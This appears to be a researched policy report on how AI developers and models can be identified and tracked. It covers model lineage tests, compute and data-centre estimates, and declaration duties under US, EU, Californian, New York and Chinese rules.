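Many companies sell AI products without revealing which model they use. When Rahman and colleagues made their list, they could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT ran on an OpenAI model, an adapted version of one, or a model that Salesforce had trained. They also could not tell whether some of Microsoft's chatbots used GPT-4. ByteDance's chatbot Tako almost certainly did not use GPT-4, but its training data and compute were unknown. Security products such as Darktrace were even harder to assess because their makers publish few technical details.

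Rahman and colleagues were certain that the companies offering two writing and chat services, YouChat and Rytr, had no large model of their own and paid for access to OpenAI's. Counting products would therefore have overstated the number of model developers by two. A count limited to documented models would have missed Tako, which may well have had a large model behind it. A company can also change the model behind a product without telling its customers, so a correct answer may become outdated.

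### Derivatives

Epoch AI's main database covers 3,731 models and, for 709 of them, names the model they were fine-tuned from. These are certainly a tiny fraction of all derivatives, because the database focuses on notable models and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model cheaply.

Counts also depend on how a list treats the derivatives it includes. *Compute-intensive models* adds the compute of the original model to that of the fine-tuning. Meta trained Llama 2-7B with 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold. Its derivative Code Llama-7B took another 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 1.1 × 10^23, so the list classes the derivative as a large model but not the original.

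Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions built OpenVLA, a 2024 model that controls robots, from Llama 2-7B and two published image encoders, then trained the result for 14 days on 64 GPUs. Its entry lists a total of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but the researchers' own training accounts for 9.7 × 10^21, or about 9%. The entry is correct, but these institutions did not carry out a training run of that size.

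Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP follows a different rule, leaving out variants of the same model, so two lists from one organisation can treat the same derivative differently. Neither method is wrong, since total compute gives some idea of how capable a model is, while the fine-tuning compute alone gives a better idea of what its developer can do.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

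A developer that has adapted someone else's model may present it as its own. If the weights of both models are available, an investigator can compare them. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately from scratch end up with unrelated weights, even when they have the same design and data. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an adapted model's weights still resemble the original's. Someone who wants to hide the resemblance can shuffle the units within a layer and rearrange their connections to match. This changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers, so a good test has to allow for it.

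If the suspected model is available only through an API, the investigator can put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because Kim and colleagues found that unrelated models also share wrong answers. The investigator therefore has to show that the two models agree more than unrelated models of similar quality do.

Even a small error rate produces many false results when researchers test many models at once. The 359 models in *Ecosystem Graphs* form 64,261 pairs. If a test wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it would produce more than 600 false family relationships. Such a test is much more useful for checking a specific suspected link than for drawing a family tree of every known model.

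Distillation is harder to detect than fine-tuning. If a student model started from different weights, its weights won't resemble its teacher's, so investigators can detect distillation only from the student's answers. No test can reveal a model that investigators cannot use, such as a private copy on a company's servers.

### Chips and data centres

Large training runs need buildings, electricity and chips, which are harder to hide than a model file, so Epoch AI also tracks hardware. It uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of AI data centres, and it has records of more than 500 large computing clusters. It also estimates how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division use.

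This information sets an upper limit on what an organisation can train, even if the organisation publishes nothing. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could do

700,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second

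The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The site could repeat it in three weeks. A developer without access to computing power on this scale is very unlikely to have a secret frontier model.

Hardware data give a poorer idea of what a developer has trained. The New Carlisle site could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours, and satellite images would not reveal it. Developers also use the same chips to run experiments and answer customers' questions. Ownership data can also mislead, because the largest owners rent much of their computing power to other companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

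Smaller training runs can go unnoticed. About 3,300 H100s, less than half a percent of New Carlisle's computing capacity, could reach 10^25 FLOP in three months. At the site's ratio of power to computing capacity, they would need roughly 5 megawatts, so they would fit easily into an ordinary commercial data centre that also serves other customers.

An organisation that only downloads a model needs far less hardware than one that trains its own. A company or government office could buy the roughly seventy GPUs needed to run Kimi K3 without appearing in any public record of chips, data centres or models.

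## Legal duties to declare a model, 2023–2026

A list built from public announcements misses any developer that announces nothing. In October 2023 the United States went further than Whittlestone and Clark had proposed and ordered companies to tell the government about their largest training runs. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws with related duties. All four regimes use a compute threshold to decide which developers the duties apply to.

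| | US executive order | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who must declare | Companies training or planning such a model; owners of very large computing clusters | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Developers of such models; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
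| Who receives the information | Department of Commerce | European Commission | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | Nothing | A list of models, but not the notifications | Safety plans and a report on each released model | Safety plans and a report on each released model |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

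### The American order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 under which the government can demand information from industry for national defence. A company that was training a model above the threshold, or planned to, had to report on three subjects:

- its training activities and how it protected them
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how it protected those
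- the results of safety tests in which people try to make the model do harm

The second item came closer than any later rule to requiring disclosure of who held a model. But only the developer had to report, so an organisation that had obtained a copy of the weights did not have to declare it.

The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second in one data centre had to report its location and total computing power. That is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

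10^26 / (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

A smaller cluster could get there by running for longer, and then only the duty to report the model would apply.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month. By that estimate, no publicly known model was above the threshold while the order was in force, although companies planning one still had to report.

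### How notification works in the European Union

The AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and regulates them in two tiers. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the lower tier at 10^23 FLOP of training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or pictures or video from text. The model's provider must keep technical documentation, give information about it to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

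The Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula for dense models, the dataset would have to be very large indeed:

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, or 17 trillion

GPT-3 would qualify, but DALL·E and Stable Diffusion would not. The threshold is only a guide, and a smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. According to The Stack, when the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

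The duty to notify belongs to the upper tier. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to match the most advanced models, and the law classes it as having "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale. *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the line, or of learning that it will pass it.
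2. It may add arguments that this particular model poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments.
4. The Commission keeps a public list of the models in this tier, leaving out trade secrets.

PPC Land reports that the notification must include the estimated compute and the method used to calculate it. A developer usually knows the size of a training run in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model before it has been trained. Providers send their documents through a confidential platform, described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so the public cannot learn of the model that early.

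A provider with a model in the upper tier must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the lower tier's paperwork, but in the upper tier they have the same duties as everyone else.

The Act applies to whoever places a model on the EU market under their own name, wherever the company is based. Offering the model as a download, through an API or inside a product counts. So does internal use, if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But the Act exempts research and testing before release. A laboratory could rely on this exemption for a model it uses only internally, while a regulator could reply that the model writes the code for products sold in Europe. The question has practical importance because the leading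 laboratories have undisclosed internal models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had to wait a year before it could penalise providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Withdrawing an open-weight model would do little about the copies people have already downloaded.

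Article 101 allows fines for negligent as well as deliberate violations. A provider can also be fined for giving misleading information or refusing access to its model. It has the right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative, but it first has to find out that the model exists. It has a panel of 60 independent experts, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that it has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

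The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th. In one set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

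### How many developers have notified?

The Commission's pages on notification and enforcement do not list the notified models or show how many there are. The Commission says only that the AI Office has received information since August 2025 and that "most of the relevant providers" have signed its code of practice. This suggests that officials have their own idea of which providers are relevant, but outsiders cannot compare it with Epoch AI's list.

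Epoch AI's list of 33 models from 12 developers would be a poor estimate of the number of notifications. The list stops around the middle of 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models put on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules. Many of the best-known models on the list may therefore not yet have gone through the notification procedure, while newer models should have.

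The evidence about summaries of training data is better, because anyone can look for them. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and judged another 20 overdue. Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others had recently released models. The researchers found some summaries almost by accident on obscure pages, so a few of the missing 20 may have been published.

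Companies that fail to publish a summary of their training data may still notify the Commission, because a summary can help a copyright holder to sue, whereas a confidential notification carries no such risk. But according to Bertuzzi (2026), an official said in March that the larger companies were also reluctant to share information with the AI Office. Almost no summaries exist for Chinese models, so the Commission's confidential records may also cover these models less well than American ones.

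### California, New York and Congress

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It relies more on publication than on private notification. When a developer releases a new model above the threshold, it must publish a report covering the model's intended uses and the kinds of data the model handles. A large developer must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. The law counts compute from both the original training and later fine-tuning toward the threshold.

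SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The summary need not describe each model in detail. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public does not see these reports.

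New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 aligned most of its definitions with those in California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. They must also file a statement identifying the company and its owners with the new state office. This filing requirement is closer to a register of developers than anything in SB 53, but the revenue threshold excludes universities, most start-ups and any organisation that only downloads a model.

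Biden's order still has no federal replacement. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer (December 2026), lists their common features: a regulator in the Commerce Department, government evaluations, and power to block dangerous models. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

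| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harms |

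If developers needed approval before release, they would have to declare every advanced model they wanted to sell. Evaluators inside the companies might also learn of models never meant for sale, which would be harder to discover under the other two proposals.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

A compute threshold set by legislators stays fixed while training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how quickly the number of models above a given threshold will rise. The researchers first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, computing prices and run length. They then estimated how many notable models would appear that year and distributed their compute below that of the largest run, following the pattern since 2010, with a few models near the top and many far below it. Finally, they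 counted the models that exceeded the threshold.

The central projection is for about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It depends heavily on investment and on how many developers can keep up with the leader.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
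|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or about 97-fold over three years. A threshold that only the largest model could reach when legislators chose it would then be about 1% of the largest run's compute and would cover many ordinary models.

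These are counts of separate training runs. DeepSeek-R1 and V3, the model it was built from, count as one, so a law that treated each version as a new model would cover more models. The projection also leaves out secret models and those that do not meet Epoch AI's standard of notability. These omissions matter most for low thresholds. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

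The projection of 10 models by 2026 is hard to check because the companies most likely to have trained them no longer publish their training compute. Grok-3 and Grok 4, both from 2025, are among the few with usable estimates. Hardware is unlikely to have limited the leading companies, since 10^26 FLOP takes about four days at the speed estimated earlier for the New Carlisle site. The true count for 2026 could therefore easily exceed 10, but this calculation shows only what the largest developers could have done.

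The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has come under pressure sooner. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also supported a revision.

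The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, which it can do without a new law. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Legislators amended other parts of the Act that year, but the text of 27 July kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. One advantage of delay is that companies planning a long training run can rely on the rule staying the same.

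### Capable models below the line

Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork for models that are no longer exceptional. It would also exempt more of the efficient models, some of which already fall below it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained with little more than half the compute of the EU threshold and about a seventeenth of California's.

Such cases should become more common as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability only halves each year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a model as good as GPT-4 would take an eighth as much after three years:

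(2.1 × 10^25) / 8 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-R1 was well below the threshold at which the EU requires notification. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's success had led EU policymakers to consider changing that threshold. Raising it would not make the model subject to notification.

Distillation can produce a capable model that falls below the threshold for declaration. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by covering a model distilled from one above the threshold if the new model's own compute cost more than $5 million. But a regulator would need to know where the training data came from, which developers rarely disclose.

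In the EU, someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they need to document only the changes. If the original compute is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as 10^23 FLOP, or 10^25 for the upper tier.

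Even large modifications can fall below this threshold. Turning Llama 2-7B into Code Llama-7B took about 30% of the original compute, so an outside company doing the same work would have stayed just under it. The robot controller OpenVLA, also built on Llama 2-7B, took less than 12%.

The rule protects thousands of small developers from duties they could not meet. But it is based on how much effort a change takes, and a change that takes little effort, such as removing a model's safety training, can matter more than one that takes a lot. Someone who removed the safety training from a dangerous model would not have to declare the result as a new model, and neither would the people who downloaded it.

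### Are there better triggers?

Despite these faults, compute is a practical first filter. A developer can estimate it before training, whereas a model's abilities become clear only later. Because it is a single number, companies know in advance whether a law applies to them. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP also exempts most small organisations, because reaching it takes about 7.2 million H100 hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs roughly $14 million, excluding failed runs and salaries.

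A compute threshold works less well as the only test, because training compute is a flawed measure of capability. Two honest developers may also calculate different totals for similar models, depending on what they include.

Instead of relying on training compute, regulators could test what a model can do. EU law already allows the Commission to place a model in the upper tier whatever its training compute, using criteria that include test results, the number of users and access to tools, according to the European Commission. This could cover a model like Kimi K2.5. But the tests come after training, when a thief may already have taken the weights, and officials can test a closed model only if they know about it and have access to it. Results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities. Capability tests can therefore usefully correct a compute threshold, but they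 are a poor way to find undeclared models.

A law can instead apply to companies above a certain size. A developer then has the same duties for all its leading models, including those it uses only internally, and cannot avoid them by training a model just below a threshold for individual models. California and New York do this in part, with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Revenue is an awkward measure because a new company with rich investors could train a frontier model before selling anything, and a government laboratory may never sell anything. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, but a large company could hide it more easily in its accounts.

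The last option is to require reports from the companies that own the computers. Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order. Such reports do not depend on the developer's honesty and can reveal a training run before it ends. However, they don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can divide its work among several providers. A cloud company may also be unable to tell training from other heavy use without inspecting the customer's work.

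### China's register of public services

China has required declarations for longer than the EU, and its requirements don't depend on compute. Its system grew out of a filing portal for recommendation algorithms that opened in 2022. Under rules from July 2023, a company must pass a review before it offers a generative AI service to the public. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes this as effectively a licensing requirement. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, approved Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models in August 2023.

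In China, companies submit a security assessment of their service, and the review focuses on content and public order. Approval usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model. The authorities publish the resulting entries. They can warn a company that breaks the rules or make it suspend its service, and other laws on data and online security provide for fines.

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filings made up to November 2025. The filings come from two registers, one for generative AI services and one for particular functions, such as producing a synthetic voice or a virtual presenter. The total is therefore not a count of Chinese models. A large company like Alibaba has many entries in the second register.

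The first register also mixes organisations in very different positions. Qian separates developers from deployers, but her developers include both companies that trained a model from scratch and companies that fine-tuned someone else's open model. Her deployers include both companies that installed an unmodified open model, and so hold its weights, and companies that only have API access. An entry therefore does not establish whether a company can train a model or, for a deployer, whether it holds one.

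The register shows that private companies have led both development and deployment since 2023. State-owned companies are the most active government-linked participants, but they have registered few models: seven from the Inspur group, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Universities and local governments mostly build specialised models, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineering. In 2021, by contrast, state institutes had helped build many of China's best-known models. Some of the difference arises because research models that never become public services do not need to be registered.

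Local subsidies probably inflate the registration figures. Dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each registered model, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Five provincial-level regions account for over 80% of development and deployment. Qian warns against treating these numbers as a measure of innovation, because some companies may file a model or choose a location to get the subsidy.

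The register has two larger gaps for anyone trying to find the strongest models. It usually records a family of models only once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry and most improvements since the first filing don't appear. It also leaves out military research, models that companies use only internally, and services offered only abroad. China's rule applies to even a small model as soon as the public can use it, whereas an American or European compute threshold could in principle apply to a large model before anyone used it.

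MERICS reports that in July 2026 Chinese regulators were considering new export restrictions on the weights and training data of advanced models. If the regulators adopted them, a developer such as Moonshot might need permission to publish its weights, and the government would have a reason to ask which organisations abroad already had copies.
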